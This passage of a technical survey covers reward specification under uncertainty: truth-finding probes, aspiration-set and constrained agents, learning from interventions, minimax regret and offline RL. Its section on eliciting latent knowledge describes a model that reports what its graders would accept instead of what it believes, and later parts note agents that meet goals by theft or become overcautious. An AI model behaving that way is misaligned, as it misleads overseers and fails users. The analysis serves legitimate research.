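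They also added irrelevant features to maths problems. Saying that a professor agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of a solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it was the most prominent of the three features in the model.

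The mix of training examples matters too. In one test, the methods had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. Training data is likely to be mostly safe in practice too, because attacks are rare.

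The methods also did badly on questions with no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about gun rights. A good method would give the opinions scores near the middle, but every method they tested was about as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

A possible remedy is to add correct labels from an easier task. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied them to the harder tasks. This scored 0.87 on the commands with a large model, but only 0.67 with a smaller one. They also tried combining many probes, in the hope that some would track the truth, and mixing easy labels with the consistency loss. Both sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably. They reused predictions, which takes less computation, instead of testing the full label search.

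### Questions beyond human judgement

People are right about most test questions. Suppose they are right about 95 of 100. A probe that tracks what people commonly believe will score 95%, while one that tracks the truth imperfectly might score 90%. A developer who compares them on this test will choose the first, although it will repeat every human mistake on harder questions. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that unsupervised methods may fail in this way when a mistaken human belief is both consistent and prominent.

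The blog experiment is a counterexample, since the labels were far more accurate than human guesses. But the question was narrow, and the task had no known competing feature, such as an expert's opinion in the prompt. The experiment shows that a correct answer can be prominent in a model when people can't supply it, though developers can't assume this is true of other questions.

The alternative is to train a model to report what it knows by rewarding correct answers wherever people can check them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback based only on a model's behaviour can't guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback in training is correct. They define an honest model as one that accurately reports its own beliefs. This is because a model that instead predicts which answers the evaluator would accept could give the same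 answers during training as an honest model.

Suppose a model answers questions about the weather, and developers grade it against the readings of a weather station. While the instruments work, an honest model and a model that predicts the grade both give the station's wind speed. If the wind gauge jams at zero on a windy day, the honest model infers from the other readings that it is windy, while the other model reports no wind. The developers would give the second answer a higher grade.

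Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out methods that use a model's activations, because two models can behave identically in training and still work differently inside. Such methods could succeed where feedback on answers fails. But a probe for what the evaluator will accept can be just as consistent as a probe for what is true, so researchers would need other evidence to tell the two apart.

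## How can an agent act when told only which outcomes are acceptable?

People often give instructions that don't ask for anything to be maximised. Someone who asks for ten pieces of fruit at no more than €1 each doesn't want an eleventh piece, or time spent haggling for a lower price. To train an agent in the usual way, a developer would have to design a reward whose expected return is highest when the agent does what was asked. It can be easier to describe the acceptable outcomes directly and look for a policy that produces one of them.

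### Aspiration sets

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, design agents whose task is to bring several measured totals into an acceptable region, called an aspiration set. Each action changes the totals in the way that a reward changes the return, but a higher total isn't necessarily better. In their fruit-buying example, the totals are the oranges o, the apples a and the cost c in euros, and the aspiration set is

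{ (o, a, c) : o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, o + a = 10, c ≤ 10 }.

An agent succeeds if the expected totals under its policy lie in the set of acceptable outcomes. The set has to be convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two acceptable points is also acceptable. Some natural instructions don't meet this condition. For example, a robot may be allowed to pass one metre to the left or right of a pillar, but not through the midpoint, where the pillar stands.

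The agent first works out what it can reach, starting from the end of the run, where no further change is possible and the future total is zero. It then steps backwards. If V(s) is the set of expected future totals it can reach from state s, and Q(s, a) is the set it can reach after taking action a there, then

Q(s, a) = the average, over possible next states s′, of the change in the totals plus V(s′)

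V(s) = every mixture of the sets Q(s, a) over the available actions.

Mixtures count because the agent can choose its actions at random.

Suppose there is only one total, and the agent's first action leads with equal probability to state X or state Y. In X, the agent's last action adds 0 or 4, so V(X) runs from 0 to 4. In Y, it adds 6 or 10, so V(Y) runs from 6 to 10. Before the first action, the reachable expected totals run from 3 to 7, so an aspiration of 5 to 6 is feasible and one of 8 to 9 is not.

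During the run, the agent derives its aspiration for the next state from its current one. The midpoint of 5 to 6 is 5.5, which lies five eighths of the way from 3 to 7. The corresponding points are 2.5 in X and 8.5 in Y, so the agent shifts its range to 2 to 3 if it lands in X and to 8 to 9 if it lands in Y. These two ranges average to 5 to 6. In either state, the agent can meet its new aspiration by choosing the larger number with a probability between 0.5 and 0.75. When a shifted range doesn't fit inside the next state's feasible set, the agent shrinks it until it does, so each new aspiration is reachable.

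With several totals, the feasible sets can have many corners, which makes them slow to handle, so Dima and colleagues use simpler shapes inside them. For two totals, they choose three reference policies, whose expected totals form the corners of a triangle. For d totals, they need d + 1 policies. Some choice of reference policies works for every feasible aspiration, but they couldn't prove how long the search takes. In their tests on random environments, the number of attempts appeared to grow in proportion to d.

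Once the agent has suitable reference policies, the algorithm guarantees that the agent's expected totals lie in the aspiration set. The guarantee requires a finite number of states and actions, known probabilities for each action's outcomes, and no way to return to an earlier state. The last condition is easy to meet in a task of fixed length, because adding a step counter to the state prevents any state from repeating, but the probabilities are usually much harder to know.

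### Expected totals and single runs

Suppose an agent acts once, its two actions yield totals of 2 and 10, and its aspiration is an expected total from 5 to 6. If it chooses the second action with probability p, the expected total is 2 + 8p, so any p from 0.375 to 0.5 meets the aspiration, even though the total in any single run is outside the range.

For some quantities, keeping the average in range is enough. If the numbers are litres of fuel and p = 0.5, a fleet's average over a thousand trips will usually be within about 0.13 litres of 6. But if they are doses of a drug that is toxic above 8, between 37.5% and 50% of patients receive a toxic dose while the average stays in range. A safety limit usually applies to each run, so an agent that meets it only on average can break it often.

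Developers can use the aspiration set to limit the probability of a harmful event. Dima and colleagues describe a total that is 1 if a run ends in an undesirable state and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this total is the probability of ending in such a state, so the aspiration set can cap that probability at, say, 1%, or at zero to forbid the event in every run.

Such a cap may conflict with the rest of the aspiration. If at most 20% of patients may receive the dose of 10, the expected dose is at most 3.6, which is below the required range of 5 to 6. An agent with a correct model can detect the conflict before it acts.

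The agent could also prefer actions that keep the variance of the totals low. If a third action always yielded 5.5, the agent would take it, and its total would fall in the range every time. If the only available totals are 2 and 10, the standard deviation is about 4 for any permitted p.

A wrong model can make even the average outcome unacceptable. If the second action actually yields 14, the same probabilities give an expected total between 6.5 and 8.

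### Learning without a model

When the probabilities are unknown, an agent has to learn from trial runs. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, give the agent a list of measurements at each step, such as the distance travelled and whether it has hit a rock. The aim is to bring the expected discounted sums of these measurements into a convex target set. Training repeats three steps:

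1. Choose a weight for each measurement, and define the reward as minus the weighted sum of the measurements.
2. Use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a policy for that reward.
3. Run the policy, record its average measurements, and change the weights to put more emphasis on the limits it broke.

The result is a mixture of the policies from all the rounds. Before each run, the agent picks one of them at random and follows it to the end. Suppose the limit on the chance of hitting a rock is 20%. The agent can meet this limit on average by picking equally often between a policy that hits rocks in 40% of its runs and one that never does. But every run that uses the first policy has twice the permitted risk.

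Miryoosefi and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the mixture's distance from the target set exceeds the smallest achievable distance by at most a term proportional to 1/√T, plus terms that account for errors in training and measurement.

Miryoosefi and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where a simulated rover had to reach a goal without hitting rocks, and 5% of its moves were random. The limits were a rock-hit probability of at most 0.2 and a return of at least −0.17. The method met both after about 8,000 steps, roughly as fast as an earlier method that maximised the return under the same safety limit. It could also make the rover spread its visits over part of the grid, which the earlier method could not. But the researchers had set the return limit slightly below what the earlier method achieved, so they already knew the target was reachable.

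Constraints can accompany an objective instead of replacing it. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) has the agent minimise a cost subject to limits, such as keeping its behaviour within a set distance of a demonstrator's.

### Tests in place of a reward

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2025) describes acceptable outcomes with tests that examine a whole run. Pass/fail tests define success. For example, one requires a simulated two-legged robot to keep its torso at least 1.2 units high at every step. Graded tests guide learning by measuring how close a run came to passing, for example by counting the steps on which the torso was high enough.

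Developers don't have to decide how many points each test is worth. The algorithm instead compares pairs of runs by a fixed set of rules:

1. Two runs that pass every test are tied.
2. Otherwise, the run that passes more tests is better.
3. If both pass the same number, the algorithm goes through the tests from hardest to easiest, and the first one that only one run passes decides.
4. If both pass the same tests, the graded results decide, starting with the measure that training has improved least.

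A neural network then learns to convert the graded results into a return, so that the better run of each pair gets the higher return. If two returns differ by 2, the run with the higher return has an estimated 88% chance of being better. A second network divides the return into rewards for individual steps, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises those rewards.

Yu and colleagues prove that this kind of training does not move a policy farther from one that always passes, provided that a run farther from the set of passing runs never gets a higher return than a closer one. No one can measure that distance during training, because the set of passing runs is unknown. The comparison rules are a heuristic substitute for the distance.

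They compared the method with the hand-written rewards that come with a standard set of simulated robots, and built their tests from the same measurements as those rewards. The table gives averages over ten trials of each trained policy. Uprightness is the cosine of the torso's angle. The methods in the two test-driven columns differ only in how they stabilise the training of the return.

| Task | Measure | Target | Hand-written reward | Tests, early stopping | Tests, rescaled gradients |
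|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, standing | Uprightness | 0.9 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Walker, standing | Height | at least 1.2 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| Walker, running | Uprightness | 0.9 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Walker, running | Height | at least 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Walker, running | Speed | at least 8 | 6.80 | 6.78 | 6.45 |
| Cheetah, running | Speed | at least 10 | 9.44 | 9.56 | 9.88 |
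| Quadruped, running | Uprightness | 0.9 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Quadruped, running | Speed | at least 5 | 3.95 | 4.00 | 4.56 |

The clearest difference is in the running walker's height. The hand-written reward combines posture and speed in one formula, and the robot trained on it ran too low. With tests, it kept its torso above the limit at nearly the same speed. No method reached any of the speed targets. (Yu and colleagues' description of the tests gives the last two speed targets the other way round, 5 for the cheetah and 10 for the quadruped, so one of their two lists must be wrong.)

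These averages can also hide failures. The quadruped's uprightness averaged 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so it was sometimes below 0.9. Test-driven training was slower at first because the agent had to learn its reward during training. It also fell well behind the hand-written reward on some tasks when Yu and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

Another experiment varied the walker's speed target. With targets of 2, 4 and 6 and the loosest posture limit, its average speeds were 2.05, 4.01 and 5.86. The same robot could run faster, reaching 7.34 with a target of 8, but it mostly stopped speeding up once its runs were acceptable, even though the algorithm was maximising a learned reward. This is probably because the first rule doesn't train the network to rate one acceptable run above another. At a stricter posture limit, however, a robot with a target of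 2 ran at 3.87.

An agent that does just enough to meet a target has little margin for error. With a target speed of 4 and the three stricter posture limits, the average speeds were 3.98, 3.96 and 3.93, all slightly below the target.

### Interventions as constraints

Sometimes no one can write down the acceptable range, but a person watching can recognise when the agent leaves it. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) trained a small robot car under a supervisor who could take the controls at any time. They assume that the supervisor leaves the car alone while its behaviour is good enough, takes over as soon as it isn't, and steers the car back to an acceptable state.

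The car scores each action a in state s with a cost Q(s, a) and takes the action with the lowest cost. With B as the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable, the supervisor's behaviour gives three kinds of constraint:

- while the supervisor leaves the car alone: Q(s, a) ≤ B
- shortly before a takeover: Q(s, a) > B
- during a takeover: Q(s, the supervisor's action) < Q(s, any other action).

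Training penalises each violation by its size. If B is 0 and Q is 0.3 for an action that the supervisor allowed, the penalty is 0.3. As written, these penalties have a trivial solution in which Q equals B for every state and action. All the penalties are then zero, but the car has no reason to prefer one action over another. Requiring a gap between the two sides of each constraint would rule this out.

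*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, explains that Q only separates good actions from bad ones and ranks the supervisor's corrections first. Q resembles the value function of ordinary reinforcement learning, but it does not estimate future reward, because the car has no reward to add up.

With Spencer and colleagues' method, the physical car learned to take a sharp right turn without collisions after 1,120 steps, 311 of them driven by the supervisor. A method that learned only from the supervisor's takeovers needed just 560 steps, 223 of them driven by the supervisor, but its steering was about 60% jerkier. It learned mostly from abrupt recoveries and ignored the smooth driving in which the supervisor did not intervene. Copying complete human demonstrations did not produce a collision-free policy within 1,680 steps. In simulation,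 Spencer and colleagues' method needed the fewest steps, both in total and from the supervisor.

How often the supervisor intervened also mattered. A simulated supervisor who took over too readily kept the car from reaching varied situations, and one who rarely took over gave it too little to learn from.

The constraints are only as accurate as the assumption about when people intervene. Spencer and colleagues labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. If the real mistake came 20 steps before the takeover, training would treat it as good enough. In the longer version, they replaced the supervisor in a racing game with a trained network that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. The resulting constraints had no single best solution, so the outcome depended on the learner's starting values, and performance levelled off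 below that of a method that asks for the right action at every step.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as at other times, but people tended to take over when the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal. A takeover is therefore evidence against a stretch of behaviour, not necessarily against the last few actions, and the absence of a takeover doesn't show that each action was good. The corrections were also worse than human demonstrations of the tasks, so the third constraint can be false too.

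Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a robot should treat corrections as suggestions. Their method adds a bonus to the reward for actions taken during a takeover, so the robot tries similar actions itself. Ordinary value learning would also credit the earlier actions that led to the bonus, so the robot would learn to get into situations that prompt takeovers. They prevent this by estimating future value with a second network trained without the bonus. The bonus has less influence as takeovers become rarer. The method raised success rates by 10% to 50% over competing ones, but unlike Spencer and colleagues' method, it needs a true signal of whether the robot completed the task.

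### What chooses among acceptable actions?

Dima and colleagues argue that unintended effects of maximisation are a safety problem. An agent that maximises a slightly wrong objective may take extreme actions to score a little higher on it. An agent with an aspiration has no such incentive once it can meet the aspiration. Many policies will usually meet it, so the agent still needs a way to choose one.

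The simplest method is to choose an acceptable action at random. Dima and colleagues suggest that a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. Suppose one acceptable action in a thousand is dangerous. A maximiser will take it every time if it scores highest, while an agent choosing at random will take it 0.1% of the time. Over 1,000 such random choices, however, the chance of taking at least one dangerous action is about 63%. Random choice protects against rare dangers in short tasks, but less well when the agent acts many times or when dangerous actions are common.

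Developers can also add safety criteria. One criterion proposed by Dima and colleagues measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state. If the agent has eight actions and each is certain to lead to a different ending, the measure is log 8. If it has only two such actions, the measure is log 2. An agent that prefers low values avoids situations where a malfunction could do a lot of damage. Another criterion favours actions that a default policy, perhaps learned from people, would also take.

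Minimising such a criterion would also be a form of optimisation, so Dima and colleagues recommend that the agent choose at random, favouring safer actions. It chooses each action a with probability proportional to exp(−βg(a)), where g(a) is the action's loss. If two actions have losses of 1 and 2, the agent takes the safer one 73% of the time when β is 1, and more than 99.99% of the time when β is 10. At the higher setting, it is nearly minimising the loss, so any flaw in the safety criterion matters almost as much as a flaw in a reward would.

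An agent whose average is acceptable may also still maximise in some runs. In the example with totals of 2 and 10, the agent does exactly what a maximiser would do in up to half of its runs. Miryoosefi and colleagues likewise mix policies that an ordinary algorithm trained to increase a reward, although training can stop early once a policy is good enough for that round. A goal with only a lower limit offers even less protection, because the maximising policy satisfies it. An agent told to achieve at least 5 may always choose 10. If maximisation itself is the danger, the aspiration needs an upper limit, which may have to apply to each run.

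Spencer and colleagues' car has a similar gap. It always takes the action with the lowest cost, but the first constraint requires only that acceptable actions have a cost of at most B. Where the supervisor has never intervened, training determines which acceptable action has the lowest cost, although the supervisor has expressed no preference among them.

None of this work shows that agents with aspirations cause less harm. Dima and colleagues' numerical experiments measure how quickly the algorithm finds reference policies, and the safety criteria are still proposals.

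### Unreachable and incomplete ranges

If no policy can reach the acceptable range, an agent with a correct model can refuse to start, but one that learns by trial may find this out only after a long search. Miryoosefi and colleagues stop training and call the problem "empirically infeasible" if the ordinary algorithm runs for too long without reaching the required reward. That failure could also mean that the algorithm is weak.

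Another version of their method returns the policy mixture closest to the target set. Which mixture is closest depends on the units, so the choice of units affects how much each limit matters, even if the developer hasn't decided that. Suppose a rover may hit a rock in at most 20% of runs and take at most 10 minutes. It has a careful policy that takes 12 minutes and hits rocks in 20% of runs, and a fast one that takes 10 minutes and hits them in 50%. If developers measure time in minutes, the closest mixture uses the fast policy in about 98% of runs. If they measure it in hours, the closest mixture uses the fast policy in about 1%.

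An unreachable target can also turn an agent back into a maximiser. Yu and colleagues' walker never reached its target speed of 8, so no run passed every test, and the rule that ranks all passing runs equally never applied. Among runs that passed the posture tests, the faster one always ranked higher, which pushed the agent to run as fast as it could. It still kept to its posture limits because the rules put passed tests first. As Yu and colleagues tightened the limit on uprightness from 0.9 to 0.99, the walker's speed fell from 7.34 to 5.55. This priority suits a developer who cares more about posture than speed, but it comes from counting passed tests rather than from anyone's judgement of their importance.

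A reachable range may still leave out something important. The aspiration set for buying fruit has no lower limit on cost, so an agent that steals ten apples satisfies it. A minimum price would exclude theft but not rotten fruit. Yu and colleagues' walker also moved less steadily than the one trained on the hand-written reward because no test covered steadiness, so they suggest adding one.

An agent that doesn't maximise has less reason to seek out such omissions, but no reason to avoid them. If the first plan it finds that counts as acceptable is to steal, it may do so. A human supervisor can object to things nobody thought to list, but only if the supervisor sees them and recognises the problem in time.

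## What should an agent maximise when its reward is known only within bounds?

An agent with an acceptable range can stop once it is inside. In many tasks, however, more reward is always better, and the agent knows only that each action's true reward lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. Suppose it has four actions with these intervals:

A [4, 5], B [1, 12], C [3, 8], D [0, 3].

The agent can drop D straight away, because even D's highest possible reward, 3, is below A's lowest, 4. In general, it can drop any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound. The intervals of A, B and C overlap, so the agent needs a rule to choose among them:

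- The worst-case rule chooses the action with the highest lower bound.
- The midpoint rule chooses the action with the highest value of (l + u)/2.
- The regret rule chooses the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the reward of the best available action minus the reward of the chosen one.

If each action's reward can lie anywhere in its interval independently of the others, an action's worst-case regret is the highest upper bound among the other actions minus its own lower bound.

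| Action | Worst case | Midpoint | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A [4, 5] | 4 | 4.5 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| B [1, 12] | 1 | 6.5 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| C [3, 8] | 3 | 5.5 | 12 − 3 = 9 |

The worst-case rule picks A, and the other two rules pick B.

### What each rule assumes

The worst-case rule treats the rewards as if an opponent set them after seeing the agent's choice. It picks A, which guarantees a reward of at least 4, and this makes sense if anything less would be a disaster. But the rule ignores upper bounds, so it would still pick A if B's interval ran from 1 to 1,000.

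The midpoint rule assumes that true rewards average to the middle of their intervals. If they instead average a quarter of the way up, the expected rewards are 4.25 for A, 3.75 for B and 4.25 for C, and B becomes the worst choice. Repeating the choice doesn't protect the agent, because if B's true reward is 1, taking B a thousand times earns 1 each time.

The regret rule assumes that what matters is the loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the rule limits this loss without assuming anything about which rewards are likely. In the example, no other action can beat B by more than 7.

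Adding an action can change which action the regret rule selects, even when the new action isn't selected. Suppose the agent gains a fifth action, E, with the interval [0, 11]. E has a worst-case regret of 12, so the rule doesn't select it. But adding E raises B's worst-case regret to 10, while A's stays at 8, so the rule switches from B to A.

Worst-case regret also depends on how the rewards are linked. If a common cause puts all three rewards at the same relative position in their intervals, the worst-case regrets of A, B and C fall to 7, 3 and 4. The other two rules still give the same answers, because each action's score depends only on its own interval.

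An agent can reduce its worst-case expected regret further by choosing at random. If it takes B with probability 9/16 and C with probability 7/16, its expected regret is at most about 3.9, although none of the rules would pick C by itself. In a single choice, its regret can still reach 7 with B or 9 with C.

### From single actions to policies

In a task with many steps, let f(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less if the return is discounted. The policy's expected return is then

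sum over all s and a of f(s, a) · r(s, a).

These frequencies are never negative, so the return is lowest when every reward is at its lower bound. The worst-case policy is therefore the optimal policy for a reward function made of the lower bounds. Likewise, the midpoint policy is optimal for the midpoints. Any standard planning method can find either policy. The worst-case shortcut requires the intervals to be independent. For example, if a developer also knows that two rewards add up to 10, those rewards may not both be at their lower bounds at once.

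Minimising worst-case regret is much harder, because regret is measured against the best policy, which depends on the reward function. A task with 10 states and 5 actions per state has 5¹⁰ deterministic policies, or nearly 10 million.

Regret adds up step by step when the rewards are known. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves this for tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. If an agent gives up 2 units of reward with one action and 3 with a later one, and makes no other mistakes, its regret is 5. If the rewards are unknown, the steps can't be treated separately, because the same reward function has to apply to all of them.

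Suppose every route to a goal crosses the same bridge, some early and some late, and the toll is fixed but unknown, somewhere between 0 and 10. If later costs count as much as earlier ones, the toll adds nothing to the agent's regret, because it is the same on every route. If the worst toll were chosen separately at each step, it could be 10 on the agent's route and 0 on the route it is compared with, which is impossible because both cross the same bridge.

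Regan and Boutilier instead repeat three steps:

1. Find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over a short list of reward functions.
2. Search all the permitted reward functions for the one that gives this policy the largest regret.
3. If that regret is larger than the first step suggested, add the reward function to the list and start again. Otherwise, stop.

The search in the second step takes most of the time, and they found the exact method feasible only for small tasks. A faster approximation had average errors well under 10% in their tests. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) builds on another way to reduce the work, considering only policies that are optimal for at least one reward function.

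Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in manageable time as the task grows. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is still NP-hard when there is only a finite list of possible environments and the policy can't choose at random.

They also study cases where the agent learns the true environment shortly before it acts but can choose only from policies prepared in advance. In their tests, going from one prepared policy to two always gave the largest reduction in regret, often to nearly zero. In the example above, if the agent prepares both B and C and learns the true rewards before choosing, its worst-case regret falls from 7 to 2. This worst case occurs when A is worth 5, B is worth 1 and C is worth 3.

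### Asking about the rewards that matter

Regan and Boutilier use regret to decide what to ask the person whose reward function the agent knows only within bounds. They ask whether one reward is at least the midpoint of its interval, so either answer halves the interval.

In the example, the agent could ask whether B is worth at least 6.5. If the answer is yes, the agent takes B, with a worst-case regret of 1.5. If the answer is no, C becomes the best choice, with a worst-case regret of 3.5.

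For tasks with many steps, Regan and Boutilier multiply the width of each action's reward interval by how often the agent's policy, or the policy that would cause it the most regret, takes that action. They then ask about the action with the highest result. In 20 random tasks with 50 unknown rewards each, the agent needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a policy it could prove optimal, and the intervals still had 68% of their original total width at that point. Always asking about the widest interval cut the total width to 16% of the original but reduced regret more slowly.

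In a larger task, dividing computing resources between two servers, the agent's regret fell almost to zero after it had asked about 12% of the 900 rewards. A developer may therefore need precise values for only a small share of the rewards. However, the simulated answers were always correct, and Regan and Boutilier leave mistaken answers to future work.

### Bounds from past data

An agent that observes a reward after each action can learn each action's average reward by trial and error. Records of someone else's decisions can speed up this learning, but they can also point to the wrong action.

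In *Learning without Knowing*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give an example with two actions and two equally common conditions. The actions earn 11 and 10 under one condition, and 1 and 3 under the other. An expert who can see the condition chooses the better action 90% of the time. The records of the expert's choices leave out the condition, so the average recorded reward is 10 for the first action and 3.7 for the second. But an agent that can't see the condition would earn an average of 6 from the first action and 6.5 from the second. The recorded averages therefore rank the actions wrongly for this agent, and more records of the same kind would not correct the ranking.

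The records do give bounds, by the same reasoning as in the survey that found only some of the homeless people in its sample. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 12. Each action appears in half of the records, and the first action earned an average of 10 in its half. In the other half, it would have earned between 0 and 12, so its true average lies between 0.5 × 10 = 5 and 5 + 0.5 × 12 = 11. For the second action, the range is 1.85 to 7.85. Researchers call these ranges causal bounds because they limit what an action would cause, not just what tends to accompany it in the records.

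Zhang and Bareinboim introduced a way to use these bounds for single choices in 2017. Liu and colleagues' version has four steps:

1. Drop every option whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound.
2. Try each remaining option once.
3. Give each option an optimistic estimate, which is its average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks the more often the agent tries it. If this estimate exceeds the option's causal upper bound, use the upper bound instead.
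4. Take the option with the highest estimate, update its average and return to step 3.

Suppose the second action has averaged 5 over a few trials and has a margin of 4, so its optimistic estimate is 9. The agent lowers that estimate to 7.85. If the first action's estimate is 8.5, the agent takes the first action instead of trying the second again.

The optimistic estimate of the best option rarely falls below that option's true average. So after trying an option once, the agent will almost never choose it again if its upper bound is below that average. True but loose bounds save fewer trials but don't lead the agent to a wrong answer.

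Zhang and Zavlanos (2020), in *Transfer Reinforcement Learning under Unobserved Contextual Information*, extend the approach to tasks with several steps. They use past records to bound the rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another. From these they calculate bounds on each action's value, the return the agent can expect after taking it. During learning, they move any estimate that falls outside its bounds to the nearest bound. The estimates still converge to the true values, because those lie within the bounds, provided there are enough records to estimate the frequencies of the recorded actions and outcomes accurately.

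*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) treats this as a general problem of learning from records before experimenting, and covers series of decisions such as a course of medical treatment. In a simulated driving task, Liu and colleagues' version learned faster and more steadily than methods that imitate the expert.

### Value envelopes

*Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (Reboul and Halconruy, 2025) also uses past records to bound values. In its setting, the agent knows the rewards but not which states its actions lead to. A value envelope is an upper and a lower bound on the best return still available from each state.

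The method builds the envelope by working backwards from the end of the task. At each step, it estimates the value from the records, then adds a margin for the upper bound and subtracts one for the lower bound. The margins are wider where the records are sparse. The agent then learns by trying actions. It lowers any optimistic estimate that exceeds the upper bound and explores less where the envelope is narrow.

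Reboul and Halconruy prove a limit on total regret, which here means the return that the agent loses while it learns. If the envelope holds, the limit applies with high probability. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the part that grows with the number of runs T is

(R + D) · √(THN) + (R + SHD) · √T,

where H is the number of steps in a run and S is the number of states. N is the number of state-action pairs that the upper bounds fail to rule out. D is the envelope's greatest width at any state, and R is the greatest range from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound at any step. The total grows with √T, so the average loss per run shrinks as T increases.

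D shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded runs. R can't fall below the true range of the values, but that range may be small. If a run has ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, an agent without an envelope has to allow for values from 0 to 10. If an envelope shows that the values at each step lie within a range of 1, R falls from 10 to 1.

The result for K requires records that cover the whole task, including bad actions. If nobody has tried an action, its upper bound stays too high for the agent to rule it out. Records of random behaviour can therefore be more useful for this purpose than records of an expert who always does the same thing.

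In small simulated tasks, the agent's total regret fell as the number of recorded runs grew, and was well below that of an agent without records. For the same number of runs, giving the agent the records themselves worked better than giving it envelopes. The main advantage of envelopes is privacy, because developers can pass on the bounds without sharing the data behind them.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

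The learning methods above rely on upper bounds because an agent that overrates an action will try it, see a lower reward and correct its estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of records, so it gets no such correction. Offline algorithms therefore tend to be pessimistic, giving low values to actions that could lead to situations missing from the records.

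In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that this caution can produce good behaviour even when the rewards are wrong. They replaced every reward in recorded runs of simulated robots with zero, a random number, or the negative of the true reward. One robot, the hopper, had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. In one dataset, its recorded runs lasted 457 steps on average. A pessimistic algorithm trained on the true rewards kept the hopper up for 808 steps. With each of the three wrong rewards, it kept the hopper up for more than 997 steps out of 1,000.

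Part of this difference arose because the wrong-reward datasets left out the moments when the hopper fell. When Li and colleagues removed those moments from the true-reward dataset too, the hopper lasted 840 steps.

The records contained the missing information. A run ended when the hopper fell, so the longest runs were usually the best. A pessimistic agent tries to stay in situations that the records cover, and the hopper could do this for long only by staying upright.

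Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the recorded reward over a feasible set of policies, those that stay within the situations and actions in the data. If every policy that solves this problem for some wrong reward is nearly as good as the true optimum, any of those rewards is good enough to train on. The theorem also requires the data to include everything the best policy would do.

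The effect disappeared when the data constrained the agent less. For another robot, every recorded run lasted exactly 1,000 steps, so length did not indicate quality. With wrong rewards, the algorithms mostly did no better than imitating the records. On hopper data from many different policies, they also generally did worse with wrong rewards than with true ones, because there were several ways to stay within the data and only some of them were good. More varied data can therefore make a correct reward more important.

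Some popular algorithms were also less robust. On hopper data from random behaviour, one of them kept the robot upright for 109 steps with the true rewards but only 13 with random ones.

Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism for each dataset and each wrong reward by measuring performance on the true task. A developer without the true reward couldn't do this, so the results show what these algorithms can achieve rather than what a developer should expect. Even with this tuning, one algorithm scored 101 on the two trial runs used to choose its settings but averaged only 59 on ten new runs.

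A good policy is therefore weak evidence that its reward was informative. Li and colleagues suggest training on wrong rewards as a control. If the best possible score is 100 and the policies trained on zero, random and negated rewards all score at least 90, most of the success comes from the data. If one of them scores 20, the reward probably contributed much more. This comparison still requires measuring the true score.

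### The costs of caution

An agent that maximises its worst-case reward may do nothing. Suppose waiting earns exactly 0 and acting earns between −1 and 100. The agent will wait, because acting could earn −1. An agent that minimises its maximum regret will act, because waiting could earn 100 less than acting, while acting could earn at most 1 less than waiting.

Long tasks make this worse. If each of ten steps earns between −1 and 5, the worst-case return is −10, even if it is very unlikely that all ten rewards are at their lower bounds. An agent that maximises the worst-case return will therefore end the run at the start if it can do so for a reward of 0.

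A cautious agent also avoids anything unfamiliar. A hospital's records contain nothing about a treatment its doctors have never used, so a pessimistic agent gives the treatment a low value, however good it is. An agent that can experiment may have the same problem if it follows the worst-case rule, because it keeps taking A, with its interval of [4, 5], and never finds out whether B is worth 12.

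An agent that stays close to the records also copies their flaws. Li and colleagues warn that offline learning can reproduce racial or gender bias in the data, and that changing the reward labels may not correct it. If the data favour bad behaviour strongly enough, the agent won't behave well even with the right reward.

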